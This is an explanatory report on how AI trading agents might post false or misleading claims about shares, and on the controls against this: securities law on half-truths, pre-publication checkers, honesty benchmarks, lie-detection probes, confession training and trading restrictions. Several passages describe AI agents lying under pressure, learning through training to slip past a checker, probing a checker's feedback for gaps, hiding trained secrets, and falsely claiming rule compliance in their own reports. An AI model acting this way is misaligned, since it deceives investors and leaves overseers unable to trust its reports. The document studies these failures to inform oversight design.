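An outside trading agent doesn't have to file reports about Tarnwell, so it has more freedom than Macquarie to say nothing. Whether its five good facts amount to a half-truth depends on what it left out. If it reports a navy order but not that the navy has just cancelled a larger one, it is like the property seller in an example the Court cites, who mentions two possible new roads nearby but not a third that might cut through the land. Leaving out an unrelated lawsuit would be harder to challenge, unless the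 post claimed to cover the company's prospects as a whole. If an agent posts "I own 1,000 shares and haven't sold any" when it will sell within the hour, that seems fairly close to a half-truth.

The Court declined to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, or whether parts (a) and (c) of the rule cover pure omissions. An investor would still have to prove scienter.

A rule that bans only "false" statements covers less than one that also bans misleading statements, as *Thompson v. United States* (2025) shows. Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, then told the people collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. That was arguably true. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal ban on false statements to the federal deposit insurer doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. One of the Court's examples is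 a doctor who truthfully says she has performed an operation a hundred times but doesn't mention that only one patient survived.

Context can still make a statement false. Thompson's invoice balance was $269,000 including interest, and he conceded that his words would have been false in reply to the question "did you borrow $269,000?" The land buyer's remark about residential property is true on its own, but it comes close to "no" as a reply to a question about commercial plans. A program that scores an agent's replies should therefore process the questions too.

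### Can a program check for omissions?

A designer could try to ban material omissions by having a program check each post before the agent publishes it. The program would need a log of everything the agent has read about the company and a model of how readers respond. It would predict the price after the post as written, then after the same post with all the omitted facts added. If the two predictions differed by more than a set limit, it would block the post.

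The program has to add up the price effects of the omitted facts. Each bad fact about Tarnwell moves the price by only $0.02, so testing the facts one at a time against a limit of $0.03 would miss a combined omission that distorts the price by $0.10. Testing them together keeps the distortion within the limit, which also limits the profit. With a limit of $0.02, the agent could at most cover its trading costs.

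This works only if the log and the predictions are good. An agent can pass by not looking for bad news, and training for profit would favour searches that miss it. The designer could require a fixed reading list, but the list might omit something relevant. *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of Apple's share price to argue that defining everything relevant to a question is hard, and probably impossible in practice in most cases. Predicting readers' responses is also the kind of work Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid. They based their standard on what a system said, not on its effects, because tracing the damage from a statement is difficult and expensive.

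A standard form would be easier to check. Every post about a company could link to a page listing its debts, lawsuits, cancelled orders and recent share sales by executives, and a program could compare the entries with public records. Readers would know what should be there, so they would take a blank as bad news, as in Milgrom's argument. The form would not help with facts outside its headings, such as a half-empty warehouse the agent noticed in a satellite photograph.

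Full disclosure also takes up space. If the log holds 200 facts and each takes 15 words, a 30-word post needs a 3,000-word attachment. Few people would read it, and the unfavorable facts would be near the end. The designer could require the agent to put the most important facts first, but then the agent would have to rank them.

Some useful posts would no longer be published. The agent whose minor true finding raised the price by $0.06 earned $40 from it. If preparing and checking the disclosures cost $50 a post, the agent would do better not to publish, and other traders would not learn what it had found.

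Rule 10b-5(b) avoids much of this burden because it requires speakers to disclose only the material facts needed to keep their own statements from misleading, rather than every material fact. A program could imitate this by requiring each post to include the logged facts on the same topic as its claims, so a post about new orders would have to mention cancelled ones. But if Tarnwell's five bad facts are about other topics, the agent can leave them out and still earn its $80.

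## Checking statements before publication and training for honesty

A designer can enforce a rule on statements by putting a checking program between the agent and its social-media account. The agent submits a draft, and the program decides whether to publish it.

### From draft to decision

The checker starts by splitting the draft into separate claims. In the post about Tarnwell, the imaginary pump maker, the sentence "They look cheap to me because Tarnwell has no debt" contains an opinion and a factual claim about debt. A checker that treated the whole sentence as an opinion would not check whether Tarnwell has debt.

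It then retrieves evidence for each claim. It needs Tarnwell's accounts for the claim about debt, the brokerage record for "I own 1,000 shares", and the navy's announcements for the claim about the navy order. Next it judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Finally it publishes the post, returns it for revision or blocks it.

An error at any step can let a falsehood through. If the search misses the navy's announcement that another firm won the order, even a perfect judge will find nothing wrong. The designer also has to decide whether to publish claims with no evidence either way. Blocking them would stop a false takeover story that only two companies could deny, but it would also stop original research that no document confirms.

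*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a checker for claims about numbers calculated from a company's accounts. US companies label the figures in their annual reports in a machine-readable format called XBRL. A language model proposes which figures and which formula the calculation needs. The checker takes the figures from the filing, and the formula from the filing, the question or a list of standard definitions. It takes neither from the answer it is checking. A solver, which tests whether a set of equations can all hold at once, then checks the answer against the figures and formula.

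Apple's 2025 accounts, for example, list $34,550 million for research and $27,601 million for selling and administration, so total operating expenses should be $62,151 million, plus or minus $0.5 million. VeriFin accepts an answer in that range, rejects any other, and abstains if it can't establish the figures or the formula. A post that rounded the total to $62 billion would apparently fail, so a checker for ordinary posts would have to allow for rounding.

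### How accurate are the checkers?

Other researchers have tested language models as checkers without such machinery. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models the accounts of 43 large US companies, in some cases with one figure altered, and asked whether the numbers were consistent. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,826 paragraphs of financial news with a misleading version that GPT-4.1 wrote, for example by changing a number or reversing a direction. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition on the same kind of data.

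| Material | Task | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 questions on company filings | Is this calculated figure right? | VeriFin | Accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones |
| The same questions and answers | The same | A language model as judge | Accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones |
| 105 sets of accounts | Is there an error? | 14 language-model runs | Nine runs flagged 95–100% of the clean accounts |
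| News paragraphs | Is this paragraph true? | 14 language models | At best 53.6% correct |
| Pairs of news paragraphs | What kind of change was made? | The same 14 models | At best 97.7% correct |
| News paragraphs | Is this paragraph true? | Models trained on such paragraphs | 96.3% correct |

An example from Hoang and Nguyen helps explain why the models failed on single paragraphs, where random guessing would get half right. In the genuine headline, Hilton's shares are up 11.2 percent since the last earnings report, and in the altered one they are up 0.6 percent. Nothing in the text shows which figure is true, so a checker has to look it up. Most of the models could name the kind of change when they saw both versions, but a checker of new posts first has to find the correct version. Even having the source document may not be enough. *MFMDQwen* (2026) notes that GPT-4o did worse than human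 experts on a benchmark of claims about long financial documents.

The 96.3 percent score probably overstates how well the models would detect manipulation in fresh news, because they seem to have partly recognised stories they already knew. Their mistakes were concentrated on stories of which they had seen neither version in training. The smallest model also scored 96 percent in development tests, about as well as one 64 times its size. Hoang and Nguyen deny that memorisation explains the result and say their models learned to spot subtle signs of manipulation.

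In Panda's test, the best run found every error and flagged no clean accounts, but it found only 79 percent of the errors when the figures included ordinary rounding. The prompt listed relationships to check, which may have made the models in the other runs more likely to report errors.

VeriFin's record is much better. In one comparison, it reached a decision on nearly 99 percent of answers and was right about 92 percent of those. It accepted no wrong answers, so all its errors were correct answers that it rejected. But the comparison included only 92 wrong answers, and a checker that misses 3 percent of wrong answers on average could still have caught them all by luck. VeriFin also covers only figures that companies have filed, so in the Tarnwell post it could check the claim about debt but not the one about the navy order.

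### Twenty false posts in a thousand

Even a fairly accurate checker can stop more true posts than false ones when few posts are false. Suppose agents submit 1,000 posts, of which 20 are false, and the checker catches 90 percent of false posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. It stops 18 false posts and 49 true ones, so about 27 percent of the posts it stops are false. For at least half of the stopped posts to be false, the checker could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8 percent of true posts.

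If the 5 percent chance of a wrong flag applies to each claim, true posts with more claims are more likely to be stopped. Assuming that the errors are independent, a true post with six claims has a 26 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, so the checker would stop about 260 of 1,000 such posts. The chance rises to 72 percent for an answer with 25 claims, which is about as many as the most persuasive chatbots made per conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

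A blocked agent can also rewrite its post and try again. If each redraft of a false post has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If authors can submit up to ten drafts, a checker that catches 90 percent of false drafts stops only about 35 percent of determined liars. Allowing three drafts reduces the liars' success rate from about 65 percent to 27 percent. But a strict limit also hurts honest authors, who could usually get a wrongly flagged post through on the second attempt.

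Redrafts aren't really independent when the checker has the right record. If Tarnwell's accounts list $30 million of loans, no rewording of "no debt" should pass. The calculation fits better when the checker judges claims by how plausible they sound. An agent can also use rejections to learn which subjects the checker has no records on. VeriFin reports which part of a claim failed and whether the number was too high or too low. This feedback helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also helps a dishonest agent find gaps in the checker's records.

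### When the agent trains against the checker

Training selects among drafts in the same way, but over many thousands of attempts. Suppose that 90 percent of an agent's false posts announce contracts and 10 percent hint at merger talks. The checker always catches the posts about contracts and always misses those about talks, so it catches 90 percent overall. The designer then adds its verdict to the agent's reward. False posts about contracts no longer earn reward but those about talks still do, so training shifts the agent towards the talks. Eventually the same checker catches none of the agent's false posts.

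This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for a good score on it. A designer measures a checker's accuracy on a particular set of posts, but training changes the posts that the agent writes. Byrd's guided agents may have exploited a similar weakness in his spoofing detector.

A designer can keep a second checker out of training and use it only for measurement. If the agent's posts increasingly pass the first checker but not the second, the agent has probably learned to get past the first checker rather than to be more truthful. The second checker stops being useful if the designer keeps adjusting the training until the posts pass it too.

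### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

A more honest agent would give the checker fewer lies to catch. Instructions alone may not make an agent honest, since most of El and Zou's models became less accurate even though their prompts told them to stay faithful to the facts. A designer needs a test that distinguishes lies from mistakes to find out whether other methods work.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. In a typical case, they ask a neutral factual question three times and add related questions to check whether the model has a consistent belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement. A second language model extracts the claim from each response. The tested model has lied if its claim under pressure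 differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth.

In some of the cases, the prompt gives the model facts in private and encourages it to tell somebody else a different story. This closely resembles the position of a trading agent that has read Tarnwell's accounts and then has to promote the shares.

In early 2025, lie rates for ten well-known models ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty score of small, older models by about 7 to 13 points, either by adding an instruction to be honest or by adjusting the model's internal representations toward honest answers.

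Newer models do better. The top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which is based on 500 unpublished examples, are about 96 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95, but an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56. The scores overstate the models' honesty somewhat because they count evasive answers and unclear beliefs, which make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses, as not lying. The people who wrote the test cases looked for prompts that made 2024 models lie, which may also make the test easier for newer models.

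A high score would be only partly reassuring for a trading agent. The benchmark measures explicit falsehoods and not omissions, so an agent that disclosed information selectively would pass, as would one that had come to believe the false claims it profits from. A model that scores well before it is trained for profit also may not afterwards.

### Reading a model's activations

A lie detector for language models looks for signs inside the model that it represents a statement as false. As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers record these while the model makes true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the statement if the sum passes a threshold.

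One well-known probe reportedly caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in how the probe's threshold had been set, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73 percent. The probe would still be useful at that rate. If the 20 false posts in 1,000 were all lies, it would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 10 true posts.

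A prompt had asked for those lies, but Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user was female. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers, which is decent evidence that the denials were lies. Balanced accuracy below is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

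| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected probe, read while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A new probe, read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An agent that learned to lie because lying was profitable would seem closer to the second column. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but partly because the researchers had chosen training examples in which the reasoning gave the secret away. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful alongside other evidence but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They didn't test models trained to evade the detectors, which would presumably be even harder to catch.

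Role-play can also make false statements harder to detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters such as a flat-earther and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed to flag the characters' false statements. Byrd's agent told Llama to write as an opinionated stock analyst, so a trading agent's posts may well be role-play too.

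Each of the eight probes also failed at least one test of whether it was tracking something other than truth. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect obedience instead of truth scores "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction, higher than "(13)", which is right but breaks it. The researchers designed a new probe that passed all these tests, though nobody else seems to have tried it yet.

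Probes also need access to the model's activations, which a customer who rents a model over the internet doesn't have. And they can't detect false statements that the model represents as true.

### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can also train a model to admit a lie, rather than inferring the lie from its activations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this method, in which a model reports when it has broken an instruction or taken a shortcut. The model first does its task and earns the usual reward. It then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in, collect the reward and keep whatever it gained from the misbehaviour.

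The earlier study *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that after GPT-4.1 was trained to admit factual mistakes when asked, it also tended to admit to hidden objectives in quite different tasks, even when its instructions pressed it to conceal them. To give the model mistakes to admit, the researchers trained it on wrong answers, which made it less accurate on those questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) says OpenAI's method misses little misbehaviour, but that both methods change the weights the model uses for its ordinary work and could make it worse at that work. Its alternative puts the confessing in an add-on that is switched off during ordinary work.

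For a trading agent, the confession could be a private note to its owner, such as "I knew that Tarnwell had loans." After reading the note, the owner would want to block the post. In the 1,000-share example, blocking the post turns the agent's $130 profit into a $20 loss, so confessing costs the agent $150. If this happens during training, the agent learns to stay silent unless an honest note earns it more than $150. A designer could keep confessions from affecting profits during training and let them block posts only afterward. That should work as long as the agent doesn't keep learning from its results after training.

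Without such training, some recent models report their own conduct badly. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what models wrote in their final reports after breaking a rule in realistic work tasks. Six open models, all of which often broke rules, produced 119 such reports. In 49 the model claimed to have complied, and in another 44 it described what it had done without calling it a violation. It disclosed the violation in only 24 and left it out of the other two.

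Google's Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 reports, and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B made no such claims in 10 reports and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made none in 5, but these samples are small. All four models are smaller than the strongest models of 2026, and breaking a work rule differs from lying about a stock. Still, an owner who relied on such reports to supervise an agent would often be misled.

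### Penalty or block

When a checker or detector flags a post, the designer can either block it or publish it and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. The table shows both options for the 1,000-share example, using the checker that catches 90 percent of false posts and flags 5 percent of true ones. The agent buys its shares before it submits the post and gets one attempt, so it loses $20 if the post is blocked.

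| Post | No checker | $200 penalty | Block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, raises the price by $0.15 | $130 | −$50 | −$5 | −$185 |
| False, raises the price by $1.00 | $980 | $800 | $80 | −$100 |
| True, raises the price by $0.06 | $40 | $30 | $37 | $27 |

A fixed penalty deters lies that would earn little, but not those that would earn more than enough to cover it. A block removes most of the gain from a lie of any size, but a failed attempt costs the agent very little. With this checker, either control alone makes lying unprofitable only up to a gain of $180. Using both raises that limit to $1,980, because the agent rarely gets the gain and usually pays the penalty.

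The block's effect also depends on timing. If the agent were allowed a second draft, the small lie would gain $8.50 on average instead of losing $5. If the agent could get approval before buying and publishing, a failed attempt would cost nothing, so any lie would be worth trying. The program should therefore publish an approved post immediately.

A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent learns from it. The assistants that retail customers connect to their brokers are already trained, so subtracting $200 from a reward that isn't used for training doesn't change how they behave. Blocking a statement before publication works on these assistants too.

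The checker's mistakes also hurt different people under the two controls. With a penalty alone, every false post the agent still writes reaches readers, even if the checker flagged it. In the example, readers overpay by $150 for each of the smaller lies, and the penalty doesn't compensate them. A firm that published posts its own checker had flagged would also have trouble arguing in court that it had no warning. With a block, the owners of the 49 wrongly flagged posts lose their profit, and other traders don't get the information in those posts.

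Having a person review flagged posts would reduce both kinds of loss. At five minutes each, reviewing 67 flags in 1,000 posts would take less than six hours, but some true news would be stale by then. Automatically deleting the flagged sentences is faster, but it can turn a false post into a misleading one made of true statements, like the shortened Tarnwell post.

### Templates, or no posting tool

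A designer can avoid most of these problems by limiting the agent to a few fixed sentences, such as "[Company] reported [item] of [amount] in its filing of [date]" and "This account holds [number] shares." If a program fills in the blanks from the filing and the brokerage record, the agent can't state a false number unless those sources are wrong. The agent also can't adjust the tone, and no language model has to judge its claims.

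The agent would still choose which sentences to publish and when, so it could profit from selective disclosure. Requiring it to publish a standard set of figures each time would reduce that profit. The templates also prevent the agent from reporting findings that aren't in any filing, explaining its reasoning, or answering questions.

Removing the posting tool stops the agent's public statements, unless the customer has connected the assistant to a social-media account some other way. The agent can still write to its owner, who may pass on what it says. The market also loses any true findings the agent would have published.

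How much an agent needs to publish depends on who runs it. A research firm earns its money by publishing, and an agent with little money may need to tell others what it has found before the price will move. Most retail customers want an agent to manage their savings, which it can do without publishing anything.

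## Limiting trades around a statement

A designer who lets an agent publish can stop it from profiting from false statements by restricting how it trades, without having to judge whether any statement is true. Benabou and Laroque suggested this remedy for insiders whose truthfulness is hard to verify. They use a model to explain why a restriction could help, but the model isn't a test of any particular restriction on real traders.

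A position cap or a trading charge applies even to an agent that never publishes anything. A narrower rule restricts only trades connected with a statement. To enforce it, the designer needs a joined log, a single record in time order of everything the agent publishes and every order it places. A program can then search the log for violations of four possible rules:

| Rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|
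| Disclosure | A post about a share the agent holds that omits its position or its plan to sell |
| Own view | An order in the opposite direction to the agent's latest published view |
| Holding | An order that reduces the position within a set time after a post |
| Separation | Position data reaching the agent that writes, or drafts reaching the agent that trades |

The program has to detect whether a post is about Tarnwell, the imaginary pump maker, and whether it is favourable. This is much easier than establishing whether Tarnwell won its navy order, which the program doesn't need to do.

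### Disclosing the position

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation already has a disclosure rule of this kind. Under Article 12(2)(d), a person who takes a position, voices an opinion about the asset in the media and profits from the effect on its price commits manipulation unless they properly and effectively disclosed the conflict of interest to the public when voicing the opinion. The opinion doesn't have to be false. Article 20 also requires people who produce or spread investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present them objectively and to disclose their interests.

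The classic American case is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). On six occasions in 1960, an investment adviser bought shares shortly before recommending them to its newsletter's subscribers as long-term investments. Each time, the price rose within days and the adviser sold at a profit. This practice is called scalping. The Supreme Court held that the SEC could obtain an order requiring disclosure without proving that the adviser meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money. It reasoned that an adviser who trades this way may, even unconsciously, choose shares whose price the recommendation will push up over shares with good long-term prospects.

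That decision interprets the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't cover genuine newsletters that give everyone the same general advice. An agent that posts to the public may therefore fall outside the Act too. In that case, the SEC would have to rely on general fraud law, which requires scienter.

How much disclosure reduces the profit from a lie depends on how wary it makes readers. In the 1,000-share example, suppose the agent adds "I own 1,000 shares and will sell them all within the hour", and readers become so wary that the false post raises the price by only $0.05 instead of $0.15. The agent's profit falls from $130 to $30. The disclosure would also weaken the effect of a true finding, unless readers could check the evidence. A program that only counts favourable posts, like Byrd's reader, wouldn't respond to the disclosure.

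Readers also learn little from a warning if every author prints it, because they can't tell which authors will really close their positions at once. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* describes a disclosure by Muddy Waters, a firm that bets against companies and publishes reports on them. The firm used to write in its reports that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication, and it has now added "possibly all".

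A designer can set a more specific rule for software. The agent logs its exit plan before publishing, a second program copies the plan into the post, and the checker flags any trade that departs from it. If the agent announced that it would sell at $12 or on Friday, selling at $10.15 within the hour would break the rule.

### Posts that hid a plan to sell

Two US criminal cases concern people who allegedly kept such plans from their followers. Andrew Left, who ran Citron Research, had hundreds of thousands of followers on social media. According to The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026), prosecutors said that he took a position in a stock, published statements to move the price and then quickly traded out without making clear that he was doing so. According to the charges, summarised in the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left*, his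 recommendations often stated or implied what position Citron held. Readers could therefore think that he would gain only if his advice proved right.

On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Left on 13 of 17 counts. His profits were more than $21 million, according to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*. Left testified in his own defence that his comments reflected his real opinions and that he hadn't believed he had to hold a position for any particular time after publishing them.

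The case bears on the disclosure rule because the government focused mainly on Left's trading rather than on false research about companies. The law firm Fenwick, in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, calls it the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller on that basis. Some of the companies he criticised later got into trouble with regulators.

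The verdict does not establish that hiding a plan to sell is always fraud, because the case against Left included other allegations. Prosecutors also accused him of concealing payments from hedge funds, and the finance chief of Grand Canyon Education testified that Left had made false statements about the company. Left's lawyers now argue that this was the only testimony tying him to false statements rather than omissions. They want a new trial because of a later investigation into trading in Grand Canyon's shares, though nobody has publicly accused the witness of wrongdoing. Law Street Media's *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects* reported in November 2026 that the court would hear the motion on 1 December and, if it denied the motion, sentence Left on 8 December. An appeal is likely.

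Critics expect the verdict to suppress useful research. In Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Yale accounting professor Frank Zhang said it would scare short sellers "into silence". It may silence some, but Muddy Waters responded by changing two words of a disclaimer, which seems a small burden.

The second case involves the founders of Atlas Trading, an online forum with over 250,000 members. They and their co-defendants had nearly 2 million followers between them. Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers' Pump-and-Dump Appeal* describes the allegation that they promoted stocks and implied they were holding their own shares while selling or planning to sell them. Prosecutors put the scheme at $114 million.

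A Texas judge dismissed the indictment in March 2024 because he thought it accused the defendants only of depriving followers of "potentially valuable economic information", which isn't property (Bloomberg Law, *Meme Stock Influencers Face Revived Securities Fraud Charges*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, reversed him on 2 October 2025. By then the Supreme Court had held, in *Kousisis*, that obtaining money or property by a material falsehood is fraud even if the person didn't intend the victim to lose financially. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, this let the appeals court read the charges as alleging fraudulent inducement, meaning that the defendants deceived followers into paying for shares.

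Perry Matlock, one of the defendants, argues on his website that posts such as "holding" and "adding" can't be securities fraud because they are about the speaker, not the company. If courts accepted this, a false claim such as "I own 1,000 shares and haven't sold any" couldn't be securities fraud either. The reasoning in *Capital Gains* counts against him, because an investor deciding how far to trust a recommendation has good reason to care what its author is doing with his own shares. But no court has decided whether Matlock's posts were false or material, or whether he intended to defraud anyone. According to Matlock's *Case Status*, the case had a new judge and no trial date in April 2026.

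### Trading against one's own view

Brokerage analysts in the United States face a stricter rule than disclosure. FINRA's Rule 2241 on conflicts of interest in equity research (*Regulatory Notice 15-30*, 2015) forbids analysts to trade against their own latest recommendation, with limited exceptions. An analyst who tells clients to buy Tarnwell, for example, may not sell it from her own account. The rule doesn't cover a retail customer's agent, but a designer could copy it.

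A literal copy of the rule would stop the liar in the 1,000-share example from selling at all. It would also stop an honest agent from selling, so the designer has to let agents change their stated views. The liar can then post "Tarnwell now looks fairly priced" and sell one second later, before anybody has read the post.

Knopman's *FINRA's New Equity Research Rule* (2015) explains that Rule 2241 bars research staff from trading on their knowledge of a report until its intended recipients have had a reasonable opportunity to act on it. A similar restriction on changes of view would make the agent wait after the second post as well. If the price falls by $0.10 during that wait, the agent makes $30 from the lie.

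Price targets leave another gap. Suppose the agent invents a contract and says the shares are worth $10.15. Selling at $10.15 is then consistent with its published view, and the agent still makes $130.

"Reasonable opportunity" is also too vague for a program to check. FINRA's earlier rule generally barred analysts from trading a company's securities from 30 days before a report on it until five days after. Rule 2241 replaced these fixed periods with the more flexible test. A fixed period may work better for software, because a program can apply it the same way to every post.

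### Waiting for the correction

A holding rule makes the agent wait before it closes its position. If the false post's $0.15 effect in the 1,000-share example halves each day as people correct the story, it shrinks while the agent waits, whereas the price effect of a true finding lasts.

| Days before the agent may sell | Remaining effect of the lie | Profit from the lie | Profit from a true finding |
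|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.15 | $130 | $130 |
| 1 | $0.075 | $55 | $130 |
| 2 | $0.0375 | $17.50 | $130 |
| 3 | $0.01875 | −$1.25 | $130 |

After three days, trading around the lie loses about $1, while trading around the true finding still earns $130. Nobody had to judge either post. Unlike a position cap or a trading charge, the rule uses the difference in how long the two price changes last.

The required wait depends on how quickly the truth comes out. If the effect of a lie halves every h days, its profit after T days is

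1,000 × (0.15 × 2^(−T/h) − 0.02),

which reaches zero when T is about 2.9h. A false claim about a contract might last a day or two before the company denies it. A false claim that Tarnwell's new pump will wear out early could take months to check. If its effect halves every 60 days, a short seller who has to wait three days still makes about $125, and the rule would have to last 174 days to remove the profit. Larger lies also need longer periods. One that moves the price by $1.00 and halves daily earns $105 after three days and becomes unprofitable only on the sixth.

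An agent trained under a three-day rule would therefore tend to learn slow lies or big ones. The period could be much longer, and US law already has a similar rule for company insiders. Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires directors, officers and large shareholders to give the company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months, whatever their intentions. But few people would publish research about a share if they then had to keep it for six months.

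Even a three-day wait before selling can put an honest speaker at risk of losing money. Suppose that unrelated news typically moves Tarnwell's price by about 2 percent a day, or $200 on 1,000 shares. Over three days, the typical movement is about $346 (200 × √3). If these movements follow a normal distribution, an agent with a true finding worth $130 has about a 35 percent chance of losing money. If it could sell after an hour, the chance would be about 5 percent. A trading agent that maximises expected reward would ignore this risk, but the owner of a small account might not. A firm that publishes a hundred findings on different companies can mostly average out the risk, so the rule favours large firms over retail customers.

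The designer also has to decide whether a new post restarts the three-day wait. If it doesn't, a dishonest agent can post a new false story just before the wait ends and sell while the price is high. If every post restarts the wait, an honest agent that comments on Tarnwell daily can never sell. Restarting it only for favourable posts would help, because an agent that owns shares could still publish bad news and sell on schedule.

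### Selling without selling

A lying agent can also lock in its profit while keeping the shares. Suppose the agent posts, the price rises to $10.15 and the agent signs a contract to deliver 1,000 shares at that price in three days. If the contract costs another $0.02 a share, the agent makes $110 however far the price then falls, and the log shows no sale until the holding period ends. A holding rule must therefore count options and other contracts tied to the company's shares, as Rule 2241 does for analysts' trades. Such contracts are rare for very small companies, so the loophole matters least in penny stocks.

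Other hedges should stay legal. Selling short a fund of industrial companies protects the agent against news that affects the whole industry, but it doesn't lock in the effect of a false story about Tarnwell. If this hedge removes half of the $346 risk, the honest agent's chance of losing money falls from 35 percent to about 23 percent, while a liar benefits little.

Trades in related companies are harder to limit. An agent could buy shares in Tarnwell's rival for the navy order, then falsely post that Tarnwell had lost the order. A program that checks only for trades in the company named in the post would miss the purchase. The designer could extend the rule to a list of competitors, suppliers and customers, but a longer list would block more ordinary trading.

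### One agent to write and another to trade

A holding period is unnecessary if writing and trading are fully separated. One agent writes about companies without seeing any positions, and another trades without seeing drafts and reads each post only when the public does. Brokerage firms are supposed to separate research and trading in a similar way, and Rule 2241 requires safeguards against trading staff pressuring analysts.

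If the trading agent is as likely to be short as to own the shares when a false post raises the price by $0.15, the gains and losses from the post cancel on average, and the agent loses its $20 in costs. But separation has the same effect on true posts. A small investor whose agent finds something new could no longer buy first and then publish, so she would have to find subscribers to pay for the research.

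Two copies of one language model may also take the same side without exchanging messages, because they read the same news and draw the same conclusions. If they agree 80 percent of the time, the post earns an average of 0.8 × $150 − 0.2 × $150 − $20 = $70. This isn't manipulation if the writing agent has no reason to mislead anyone. It becomes a problem if the designer trains both agents on their combined profit, because the writing agent is then rewarded for posts that help the trading agent and can learn to write more of them without seeing the trading agent's positions. The separation rule therefore has to cover rewards as well as messages, and the designer should reward the writing agent for accuracy or readership, never for trading profit.

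An owner who wants to manipulate the market can exploit the separation of posting from trading. He runs one agent that only posts and another that only trades, passes information between them himself, and can use each agent's log to show that it obeys every rule. People can divide the work too. According to the prosecutors, Left gave hedge funds advance notice of his reports in exchange for a share of their trading profits and used false invoices to hide the payments.

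The joined log therefore has to cover everything that one owner controls or is paid for, not just one agent. A firm can build such a log for its own agents, and has good reason to if it worries that they will accidentally learn to manipulate. A retail broker sees only the orders and a social-media company only the posts, so neither can apply any of the four rules to a customer who keeps the two accounts under different names.

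## Finding and sanctioning false statements afterwards

After a suspicious price move, investigators can combine the records that a broker and a social-media company hold separately. They usually start with the trades, because exchanges scan those automatically. A regulator can order a social-media company to identify an account's owner, but someone first has to notice that the account is relevant.

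### Matching posts to trades

Suppose a regulator suspects that someone is lying about Tarnwell. She can test this in four steps:

1. Collect the public statements about Tarnwell, with their times of publication.
2. List the brokerage accounts that built a position before a statement and closed it soon afterwards.
3. Measure the abnormal price move, which is the change in Tarnwell's price minus the change one would expect from the market as a whole.
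4. Check whether the claim proved false.

Without the last step, the test would also pick out honest researchers, who may place exactly the same orders as a liar.

A single small lie is hard to find this way. In the 1,000-share example, the false post raises the price by $0.15, or 1.5 percent. If unrelated news typically moves Tarnwell's price by 2 percent a day, it moves the price by about 0.8 percent in an hour, and a rise of 1.5 percent within an hour happens by chance about once a week. The list of accounts will also include innocent traders. If 2,000 accounts trade the share and each has a 2 percent chance of buying before the post and selling after it for unrelated reasons, about 40 will match by coincidence.

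Repeated lies are much easier to find. If the coincidences are independent, on average fewer than one innocent account matches two false posts, and the chance that any matches three is under 2 percent. Real coincidences aren't independent, because some people buy and sell penny stocks all day, so the regulator would want more than three posts. She can look for accounts that keep profiting around false claims without knowing who wrote the claims. An agent that changes its username after every lie therefore gains little protection unless it also changes its brokerage account, which is harder because brokers check their customers' identities.

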